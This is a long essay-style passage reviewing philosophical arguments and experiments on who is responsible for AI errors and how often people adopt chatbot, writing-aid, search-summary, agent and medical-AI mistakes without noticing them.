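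People are often to blame for not knowing something, but usually because they neglected to find it out. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that this kind of blame doesn't apply to the strange errors of neural networks. A person who misidentifies an elephant will probably call it something similar, such as a hippopotamus, but a network's second choice for a cube may be a hippopotamus. Until somebody develops a theory of what triggers such errors, neither engineers nor users can predict what they will be or how serious.

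Marta's false trial result probably isn't a strange error in this sense. A careless person could also have misreported the finding, and users of AI summaries can be expected to know that the summaries are sometimes false. But suppose she had used a network to sort 10,000 brain scans, and it had labelled some tumours as meningitis because of a faint pattern from one hospital's scanner. Suppose also that she and the developers had tested the network carefully and found nothing wrong. Her published figures would be false, and it would be hard to say what anyone should have done differently.

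For such cases, Rathkopf and Heinrichs want ways to compensate people without having to find a culprit. But they think AI is unlikely to cause harm for which nobody is even partly to blame. Engineers and doctors who know that strange errors occur can allow for them when deciding where to use a network, and they are to blame if they hide the problem from patients. Somebody may therefore be to blame for using a network where a strange error could do serious damage, even if nobody is to blame for failing to predict the particular error.

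They also consider a rule against networks whose mistakes are too bizarre. Testing could never rule out a worse mistake. The rule might also lead a hospital to reject a network that was right 990 times in 1,000 in favour of one that was right 950 times but made more familiar mistakes. More patients would then receive a wrong diagnosis, though their doctors might find the errors easier to anticipate.

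The table applies the different views to Marta's two mistakes.

| View | The false trial result | The mislabelled scans |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing doesn't lessen responsibility | Marta, and perhaps the company too | Marta, and perhaps the company too |
| The AI is only a tool, as in Janet's case | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer |
| The AI is part of the user's mind, as in Janet's case | Marta | Marta |
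| Responsibility depends on the user's capacities | Marta, if she could still judge and check for herself | Depends on what she knew of the risks and how the developers designed the tool |
| Only people can vouch for claims | Marta, who asserted it | Marta, who asserted the figures |
| Nobody can foresee a strange error | Anyone who neglected a reasonable check | Perhaps nobody, though victims should still get compensation |

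Some of these disagreements disappear once we separate blame from the duty to put things right. Marta should correct both articles because they carry her name and other people may act on them. She has that duty regardless of whether she was careless or whether the AI was part of her mind. The views still conflict over the scans. If outsourcing never lessens responsibility, and responsibility includes blame, then Marta deserves blame for an error that Rathkopf and Heinrichs think nobody could have predicted. Their view is more convincing here, provided that she tested the network and reported how she had used it.

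In the case of the trial result, the choice of interface also affects who is to blame. A company that tries hard to make its assistant go unnoticed has a weak excuse when customers miss a mistake. But a noticeable interface can protect the company and no one else. If the assistant attached "check this claim" to every sentence, Marta might see hundreds of reminders a month, nearly all beside true sentences. The company could later point to the reminder beside the trial result, even though it gave her no reason to check that sentence rather than another. A link that opened the trial report at the relevant result would make it fairer to expect her to check.

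## Do chatbots, writing aids and agents disappear in use?

It isn't obvious that people stop noticing chatbots, writing aids and agents the way a carpenter stops noticing a hammer. Hammers, canes and the smart trolley direct their users' attention to something else, such as a nail, a kerb or a shelf of cereal. Much of the AI that people use in 2026 works differently. A chatbot answers in sentences, a writing aid proposes the next few words, and an agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, can work while its user is in another room.

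Philosophers seem to disagree even about chatbots. In 2018, Wheeler thought users were "much more likely" to notice an assistant they talked to, such as Siri or Alexa, than one that projected information into their field of view. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (2024), Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue that chatbots become transparent in use, and want developers to make them more noticeable.

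### What a chatbot's user stops noticing

In 2023, Heersmink and his co-authors examined ChatGPT and Google's Bard, now called Gemini. Both ran on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The paper distinguishes three properties that people call transparency. "Reflective transparency" is explainability, which covers both the training data and the reasons for a particular answer. "Phenomenological transparency" is transparency in use. Informational transparency is again how easily someone can understand the output.

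ChatGPT produced the sentence "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" without giving a source. The sentence is informationally transparent because anyone who reads basic English can understand it, but hardly any user could have explained how the model arrived at it.

On this account, the parts that become transparent in use are the text box, the icons and the scroll bar. It doesn't follow that users overlook the answers. A newspaper reader can ignore the ink and understand each sentence without effort, but still think the columnist is wrong. Heersmink and colleagues borrow Wheeler's argument that people don't reflect on a transparent system's output, and they conclude too quickly that people who use a smooth interface don't examine the answers.

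They also describe something that users plainly notice. The American philosopher Don Ihde distinguished four relations that people have with technology. In an embodiment relation, a person deals with the world through a device. A FutureLearn course gives the example of a phone, since callers speak to other people through it. In a hermeneutic relation, a person reads a device, such as a thermometer, to learn about the world. In a background relation, a device such as an air conditioner affects people who aren't dealing with it.

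The remaining relation is the alterity relation, in which a person deals with the technology itself as a "quasi-other", something more than an object but less than an animal or a person. Chatbots encourage this by calling themselves "I", accepting corrections and answering follow-up questions. ChatGPT's replies appeared word by word, as if someone were typing, and the pause before a reply could feel like thought.

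A user who treats a chatbot as a quasi-other must be noticing it, but *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment* (Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann, 2025) offers a way to explain how the chatbot can also seem to disappear in use. Years of messaging have given people habits that they carry over to ChatGPT without thinking, even typing "thank you" after a helpful reply. Users stop noticing the keyboard, the app and these habits, but they still attend to the quasi-other and know that it isn't a person.

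Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann point out that Siri and Alexa, Wheeler's examples, needed specific commands and often failed in frustrating ways. Users may therefore have noticed these assistants partly because they broke down, a problem that better chatbots have largely removed. Users still notice a conversational partner, and *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that talking with one is genuine conversation, not a simulation. Even if that is right, it is little help in deciding whether to believe the answers, since people can also have genuine conversations with someone who is dishonest or foolish.

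### Answers that look like testimony

People learn much of what they know from testimony, by believing something because someone said it. Suppose a visitor asks a stranger the way to the station and believes his reply. Philosophers disagree about what entitles her to believe it. Reductionists think she needs positive reasons, such as evidence that local people usually give good directions. Non-reductionists think she may believe him without such reasons unless she has a defeater, which is a reason to doubt his reply, such as signs that he is drunk.

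A chatbot's output has the form of testimony, but Heersmink and his co-authors deny that it is testimony. They call chatbots "surrogate experts", the philosopher Thomas Simpson's term for tools that can't testify but can direct people to what real experts have said. Both theories face a problem when a user mistakes the output for real testimony.

The non-reductionist Tyler Burge argued that an intelligible statement indicates a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards truth. The first inference fails for a language model, which can produce an intelligible sentence without being a rational source in Burge's sense. The user then feels entitled to believe the sentence on grounds that don't support it. A user who knows that chatbots make things up has a defeater, or reason to doubt the sentence, but it applies equally to every answer.

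Reductionists hold that we need positive reasons to trust a speaker, but a chatbot can seem to provide them. Being articulate, consistent and confident counts in a speaker's favour, and a chatbot may be all three even when it is wrong.

Some invented numbers show how this creates too much trust. Suppose 80 per cent of strangers know the way to the station, and that strangers sound confident 90 per cent of the time when they know it and 30 per cent of the time when they don't. Confidence is then three times as likely from a stranger who knows, so it raises the odds that the stranger is right from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92 per cent. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 80 per cent of the time but sounds confident in 95 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers. Its confident answers are still only 80 per cent likely to be right, but someone who judges its confidence as she would a stranger's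 will put the chance at 92 per cent.

This doesn't refute either theory, since both are about testimony and the user has misapplied them. A reductionist could also have good reasons to trust a chatbot, such as a measured record of accuracy in the subject she is asking about. Heersmink and colleagues want users to judge chatbots as laypeople judge experts, by their track record, their biases and what other experts think of them. But secrecy about the training data makes it hard to know which subjects a chatbot's good record covers. Users can still compare an answer with what they already know, or look it up elsewhere.

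### The Mona Lisa and the missing breakdown

In March 2023, Heersmink asked ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa. The paper's main text gives the answer as 1815 and a footnote gives it as 1802, both about three centuries too late. By July, ChatGPT was answering 1502. A user who already knows roughly when Leonardo lived is in a position to notice a mistake like the earlier one.

A user who knows that Leonardo was a Renaissance painter stops when a chatbot's sentence about him gives the date 1815. The conversation halts, the chatbot becomes "unready-to-hand" in Heidegger's terms, and the user may start to doubt its earlier answers too. A user who has never heard of Leonardo carries on, because a false sentence interrupts only people who know enough to find it odd.

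The paper calls such errors "impossible to detect" for people who don't know the subject. That is too strong, because the first ten results of an ordinary web search all gave the right date. But such people have no reason to search, however closely they attend to the chatbot.

Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but some of the remaining ones are much harder to notice. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a Google search summary that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. Hardly anyone would catch that error from general knowledge, which is enough to catch a claim that Leonardo made a painting three centuries later than he did.

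Heersmink and colleagues recommend that developers avoid designs that make a chatbot seem like a person who knows things, and that they reduce its phenomenological transparency, for instance with source links and confidence scores. They accept that reminders of a chatbot's limits will interrupt the flow of conversation, which is part of what makes a chatbot useful, and leave developers to find a balance.

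The first recommendation fits the diagnosis better than the second. If people trust a chatbot partly because it seems like someone, giving it a face and a warm voice would make it more noticeable but might also increase undeserved trust. This possibility weakens the idea that conversation protects users. The occupants of Haque's talking building might also believe what it tells them because it seems like someone.

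### Suggestions inside a sentence

An inline writing aid displays its suggestions in the document, just ahead of the cursor. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that when a suggestion appeared, participants' attention went straight to it and they began to judge whether they agreed. One participant was still framing a sentence mentally when the suggestion arrived. Another typed faster to keep the assistant from suggesting ideas.

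So these writers noticed the tool and evaluated what it offered, but evaluating its sentences took the place of composing their own. For example, a writer who wants to say that a policy failed because of its cost may see the suggestion "failed because of poor planning", find nothing wrong with it, and never return to the point about cost.

A writing aid's suggestion becomes hard to notice only after the writer accepts it. It then appears in the same typeface as the rest of the document, and *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) explains why this should make it harder to remember which words came from the AI. Unlike a hammer, which the carpenter stops noticing while using it, an accepted suggestion goes unnoticed later, when the writer rereads the paragraph and mistakes the AI's false claim for something she once knew.

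### Summaries above the search results

People read a search summary much as they read a thermometer, without talking to it, and many go no further. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 per cent of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary, typically 67 words long.

| After seeing the results page, users... | With an AI summary | Without one |
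|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The summaries may not have caused all of these differences. Longer searches and searches phrased as questions were more likely to produce a summary, and a person with a simple question may not need to click anything. But the table does show how rarely users could have found a mistake through the summary's own sources.

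Following the links wouldn't always help. The AI company Oumi tested Google's summaries on 4,326 searches for the New York Times. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 per cent when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of those correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 in 100 to 40. The questions came from a deliberately difficult set, and Google objected that they don't resemble what people search for, so errors are probably rarer in everyday use.

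A search summary is much like the road sign that Wheeler recommends, and Google even prints a warning below it that it may contain mistakes. Most users take the answer and leave, as drivers read a sign and drive on.

### Glasses and earpieces

A wearable can talk to its user or alter what she perceives. Smart glasses that answer spoken questions are chatbots in a different device. Glasses that label each product in a shop would work like the smart trolley, except that the user wouldn't even have to glance at a handle.

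Translation shows how completely the second kind could disappear. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann quote an earlier paper that imagines software translating video calls so seamlessly that people no longer notice it. Suppose an earpiece did this at a business meeting and dropped the word "not" from "we can not deliver by Friday". The listener, whose attention is on her supplier, would believe that the supplier had promised Friday. The sentence would sound normal, so nothing would prompt her to question the translation. If she discovered the mistake on Friday, she would probably blame the supplier first.

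*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) predicts that more AI will disappear in use. People work through a keyboard as a tool, and they work with a voice assistant as a quasi-other, something like a partner. Ambient AI would be in a background relation to people, shaping what they produce without appearing to them as a tool or a partner.

### Agents working out of sight

A carpenter who no longer notices the hammer still watches the nail and sees it bend, but someone who has handed a job to an agent may be paying attention to neither the tool nor the work. One person interviewed by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) for *Looks Fine to Me* watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another gave the agent a prompt, did something else and came back to inspect what it had built.

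Anthropic analysed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that it typically worked unattended for about 45 seconds at a time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest 0.1 per cent of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

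The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which is close to the seamless but alert use that Naeem and Hauser hope for. But the figures measure interruptions, not errors caught, and in 17 per cent of cases people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

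Agents do leave evidence of their work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) calls the information that an agent displays about its progress a "trace", and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that many agents add a summary at the end of a task. A user who reads only the summary is again relying on apparent testimony, this time about work that she didn't watch.

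Developers have found their own ways to oversee agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. They set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, sometimes watched it and reviewed the code afterwards. But the code was hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

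Dissanayake and colleagues tested what happens when that guarantee fails. In their experiment, 36 people with at least basic programming skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks caught in two others, and had a silent fault that the checks missed in the last two. The researchers had told all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

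Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 5.8 minutes on those tasks and 10.8 minutes on the ones where they succeeded.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results support Naeem and Hauser's advice to keep training experts, and are evidence against the idea that people will learn to notice an agent's failures just by using it a lot.

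A visible failure could bring people's attention back, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Different ways to miss an error

The products differ in where the user's attention is when an error arrives, and so in what could bring the error to light.

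| Product | What the user attends to | When an error could surface | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The answer and the quasi-other giving it | On reading, if the user knows the subject or checks | Misplaced trust in a source she notices |
| Inline writing aid | The suggestion, then her own text | Before she accepts it, or on a careful reread | The machine's words pass for her own |
| Search summary | The answer | On reading, or if she opens other pages | Quick trust in a source she notices |
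| Wearable that labels or translates | The world or the other speaker | When events contradict it | The tool disappears |
| Agent | Something else, then the result or summary | When a check fails, on review or after release | Nobody is watching the work |

Wheeler's worry applies almost exactly to a wearable that labels or translates, and to a writing aid once the writer has accepted a suggestion. It applies poorly to chatbots and search summaries, because their users can see that a machine is supplying the answer. These users lack a reason to doubt this answer more than the last one.

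Applying the same remedy to every product would therefore often achieve little. A soft tone before each translated sentence would remind the listener at the business meeting that she was hearing software, and she might ask the supplier to repeat the date. A chatbot's user already knows she is talking to software, so a tone before each reply would add nothing. An agent's user may be out of the room while it works and never hear the tone.

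## How often people take over AI errors without noticing

Someone who believes an AI's wrong answer may not have noticed anything to question. She may have decided that the AI was more likely to be right than she was. Or she may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. Wheeler is worried about errors that go unnoticed, but most experiments record only the final answer, which is the same in all three cases.

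*A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* (Fan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between handing some of the work to an AI and also handing over the monitoring of that work. A student who asks an AI for an outline and then checks it against the assignment is still monitoring the work. A student who asks the AI to plan the essay, find the evidence and assess the draft has handed over the monitoring too. Researchers can't tell these students apart by the quality of their essays alone. They could also ask how confident each student is, for example, or see what changes when mistakes cost money.

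### Wrong answers to trick questions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

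In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants could ignore it.

People with a chatbot opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones.

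The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were answers that people often give without help. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the questions, including those where nobody opened the chat. If the whole loss came from the 52.8 per cent of cases where people opened it, they lost a correct answer in about 27 of every 100 consultations that gave wrong advice. They would probably have been wrong anyway in most of the other cases where they followed the advice.

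Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Another of the experiments suggests that many people could have caught the errors. Shaw and Nave offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. Since the questions were no easier, the control group probably checked less than they could have. They seem to have left the monitoring to the AI, although the results would be the same whether people noticed nothing or couldn't be bothered.

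The same results support using the chatbot. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3, so on these figures a chatbot that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time would improve people's scores overall. One that was right 95 per cent of the time would raise them from about 46 to 69 per cent, if people kept using it the same way. Following an AI without much thought can therefore be a reliable way to form beliefs, even for someone who adopts most of its errors.

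### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined whether people who don't know the answer to a question still decline to respond when an AI gives them an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

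In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, people with AI also got fewer questions right (9.2 per cent) than people without it (27.5 per cent). So as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI replaced a correct answer they would otherwise have given on about 18 questions in every 100. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI who weren't paid for accuracy had an average confidence of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those working alone.

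Financial incentives helped a little. When the researchers paid 10 cents for a correct answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, people asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still seldom declined to answer. At those stakes, answering pays whenever someone thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong, and people with AI still rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. Answering made sense at that level of confidence, so their mistake was believing the AI too much.

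Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and an AI that is usually right elsewhere gives people some reason to trust it about a turtle. In many cases, then, participants could have been deferring to the AI knowingly. The last experiment is closer to everyday use of search summaries, because the advice appeared automatically. Without payment, people declined to answer 35 per cent of the questions when they had no advice and 1 per cent when they saw it.

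Fan and colleagues describe an older experiment by Ferguson and others that points in the opposite direction. Access to the internet made people volunteer fewer answers, and the answers they gave were more accurate. The single answer a chatbot gives may be what persuades people that they know enough, whereas a search engine gives them places to look.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Doctors know more about medicine than film-watchers know about turtles, and they have stronger reasons to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual sources. For half of the doctors,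 the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given only sound recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for doctors given some faulty ones. If the errors did not affect the second group's accuracy in the three cases with sound recommendations, they lowered its accuracy in the faulty cases by about 29 percentage points.

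That number combines two effects. A doctor with a faulty recommendation received bad advice, and she also missed the good advice the other doctors got. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the two effects.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but in some, chosen at random, the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors arrived at the assistant's wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

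After statistical adjustment, doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 55.8 per cent of cases when they could see it and 38.8 per cent when they couldn't. So about seven in ten of these apparent adoptions of the AI's error might have happened without the AI. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and with 13 doctors the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to quite large. Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

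### When a wrong label creates its own evidence

Naeem and Hauser expect a tool's errors to clash with the user's other beliefs. A clash is less likely if the user forms those beliefs by acting on what the tool told her. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) created such a situation in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using an imaginary disease and an untested drug.

In the first experiment, 105 doctors each decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients with a drug. The researchers told them that an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to it. The labels were meaningless, since 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated ones recovered in both groups. The doctors saw the outcome after every decision.

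The doctors treated 89 per cent of the "high" patients and 56 per cent of the "low" ones. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both.

At those treatment rates, about 65 per cent of the "high" patients would recover, but only 48 per cent of the "low" ones, because fewer of them received the drug. A doctor who went by her general impression of who was getting better would therefore have thought the AI was right. To discover the error, she had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

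The second experiment removed this false confirmation. The drug was useless, since 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 doctors still treated far more of the "high" patients than of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the others, when the correct answer was zero. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the study.

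Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have had good reasons to defer, since they knew nothing about the disease and doctors are normally right to follow established classifications. This explains their treatment decisions better than their ratings, which they gave after watching 60 patients. If the doctors had deferred knowingly, those who considered the AI more reliable should have followed its labels more closely. The researchers asked about this in the first experiment and found no such relationship. This is weak evidence that the doctors were influenced by the labels without deliberately deciding to trust them.

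### Opinions picked up while writing

The clearest evidence of unnoticed influence comes from research on writing assistants. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Participants whose AI assistant favored one side were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

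A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech later tested more topics, including the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. In two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, participants wrote about one of these topics while an AI assistant suggested biased completions. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Most were unaware that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

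The tool was noticeable, since these writers could see its suggestions as they appeared, but they missed its slant. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) reports that most of them described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced".

The suggestions also changed people's opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the argument themselves, and psychologists have found that arguing for a view can make someone more inclined to hold it. Someone who has just written half a paragraph against the death penalty has more reason to feel that the view is her own than someone who has only read an article against it.

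This research doesn't show how often people pick up false beliefs, because an opinion about the death penalty isn't an error in the way a wrong diagnosis is. But the same process could plausibly give people false beliefs, for instance if a biased suggestion included an invented statistic.

### Biases that carry over

Some experiments suggest that people learn an AI's errors and keep making them after they stop using it, which would not happen if they were only deferring to it.

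In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more happy or more sad overall. They did this alone 150 times, and any bias they began with soon disappeared. For the next 300 groups, they gave an answer, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed.

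This design is useful because people answered before they saw the AI's answer, so a bias in those first answers can't be deference to it. The researchers found that working with the biased AI increased people's own bias. That can happen without anyone deciding to trust the AI.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* used a simpler task, in which people classified samples of dark and light cells. The AI gave wrong advice about samples in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark. People who knew nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29 per cent of these samples, but only 5 per cent of the equally difficult samples in which 60 per cent of the cells were dark. In the second phase, the figures were 19 and 3 per cent. This difference suggests that people had picked up the AI's particular mistake, rather than just finding close cases hard.

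The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time and another that it was right 80 per cent of the time. These statements mean the same thing, but the first group misclassified 13 per cent of the critical samples in the first phase, while the second misclassified 20 per cent. Warnings failed with the writing assistants, but this one probably worked because people could look at the cells and see which colour was more common. A writer who knows that an assistant is biased has no such simple way to check her own opinion.

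### How often current systems are wrong

The researchers in these experiments made the AI give wrong answers in anywhere from a fifth of cases to nearly all of them. Current systems make far fewer errors on most questions, although the rate depends on the subject. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial published in February 2026, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (made-up details) in 6.5 per cent of responses from AMIE, a medical model. Google's search summaries were wrong about 9 per cent of the time in the test described earlier, which used deliberately difficult questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives, but often answered the others correctly.

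The errors that remain mostly look plausible. The cardiologists often described AMIE's errors as "mild". In one case it assumed the patient's sex, and in another it reported a feature on a heart scan that the scan report didn't explicitly mention. A careless colleague could have made either mistake. Getting a turtle's colour wrong, or a museum's opening date wrong by a year, is no more unusual.

*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes on medical appointments, found that human review could reduce clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to recognise that something is missing. For example, a doctor who reads "allergic to aspirin" can correct it if she remembers that the patient said penicillin, but if the draft leaves out allergies altogether, nothing in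 it reminds her that the patient mentioned one.

General knowledge therefore does little to help people notice the typical errors of current AI systems, but specific knowledge of the subject still helps. Cardiologists who reviewed AMIE's work caught most of its hallucinations.

If 6.5 per cent of AI answers contain a significant error and people accept 80 per cent of wrong answers, they take over an error in about 5 of every 100 answers. This estimate combines figures from heart cases and trick questions, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. The true share could be higher if people check less when errors are rare, or lower if they look up the answers that matter to them.

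### Does expertise help?

Naeem and Hauser's proposal depends on people becoming better at detecting failures. There is fairly good evidence that knowledge of the subject helps, though less than one might hope.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

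| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was correct. It mainly helped them keep a correct judgement when the AI disagreed. But even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

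Reviews of other medical studies find a similar pattern. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. It also cites studies in which people agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, so their trust was not completely blind. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with an AI's errors more often.

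Resisting an AI is useful only if the AI is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. When the recommendation differed from their own diagnosis, professors accepted it 66 per cent of the time and junior residents 80 per cent. Professors rejected it in 26 cases, and their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of them.

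This looks like underreliance (rejecting correct output) rather than overreliance (accepting wrong output). The AI in this study was very good. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their own errors after seeing its recommendations and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had initially disagreed with the clinician in only 13 of those 46.

People with little experience can also catch errors. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model made more accurate diagnoses than students without one or the model alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions markedly reduced the benefit.

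There is less evidence that knowing about AI helps. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with faulty recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so they may have done even worse without the training. Requarth describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those with greater AI literacy were more confident in their estimates of how well they had done, but their estimates were less accurate. Among the programmers described earlier, more skilled ones caught more of an agent's silent faults, but those who had used agents before did not catch detectably more.

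Requarth also doubts that expertise protects people from subtler influence. A neuroscientist who asks an AI for comments on a grant proposal can reject every suggestion that gets the science wrong. She may still spend the afternoon on the weakness the AI mentioned and never think about a more serious one. Noticing that her attention has shifted takes knowledge of her own thinking, and she may be no better at that than anyone else. In an experiment that Requarth cites, estate agents valued houses after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but unlike the students, the agents largely denied it.

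### What the experiments leave out

Hardly any of these experiments measured whether the AI was transparent in use, the condition that worries Wheeler. Most measured something related, as the table shows.

| Experiments | How often the AI was wrong or biased | Evidence about awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | About half the time | Whether people opened the chat, and how confident they were |
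| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly always | Requests for advice and, in one experiment, confidence |
| Vinas and colleagues | The labels were meaningless | In one experiment, how reliable people thought the AI was |
| Cornell Tech's writing assistants | Consistently biased | Whether people noticed the bias and its influence |

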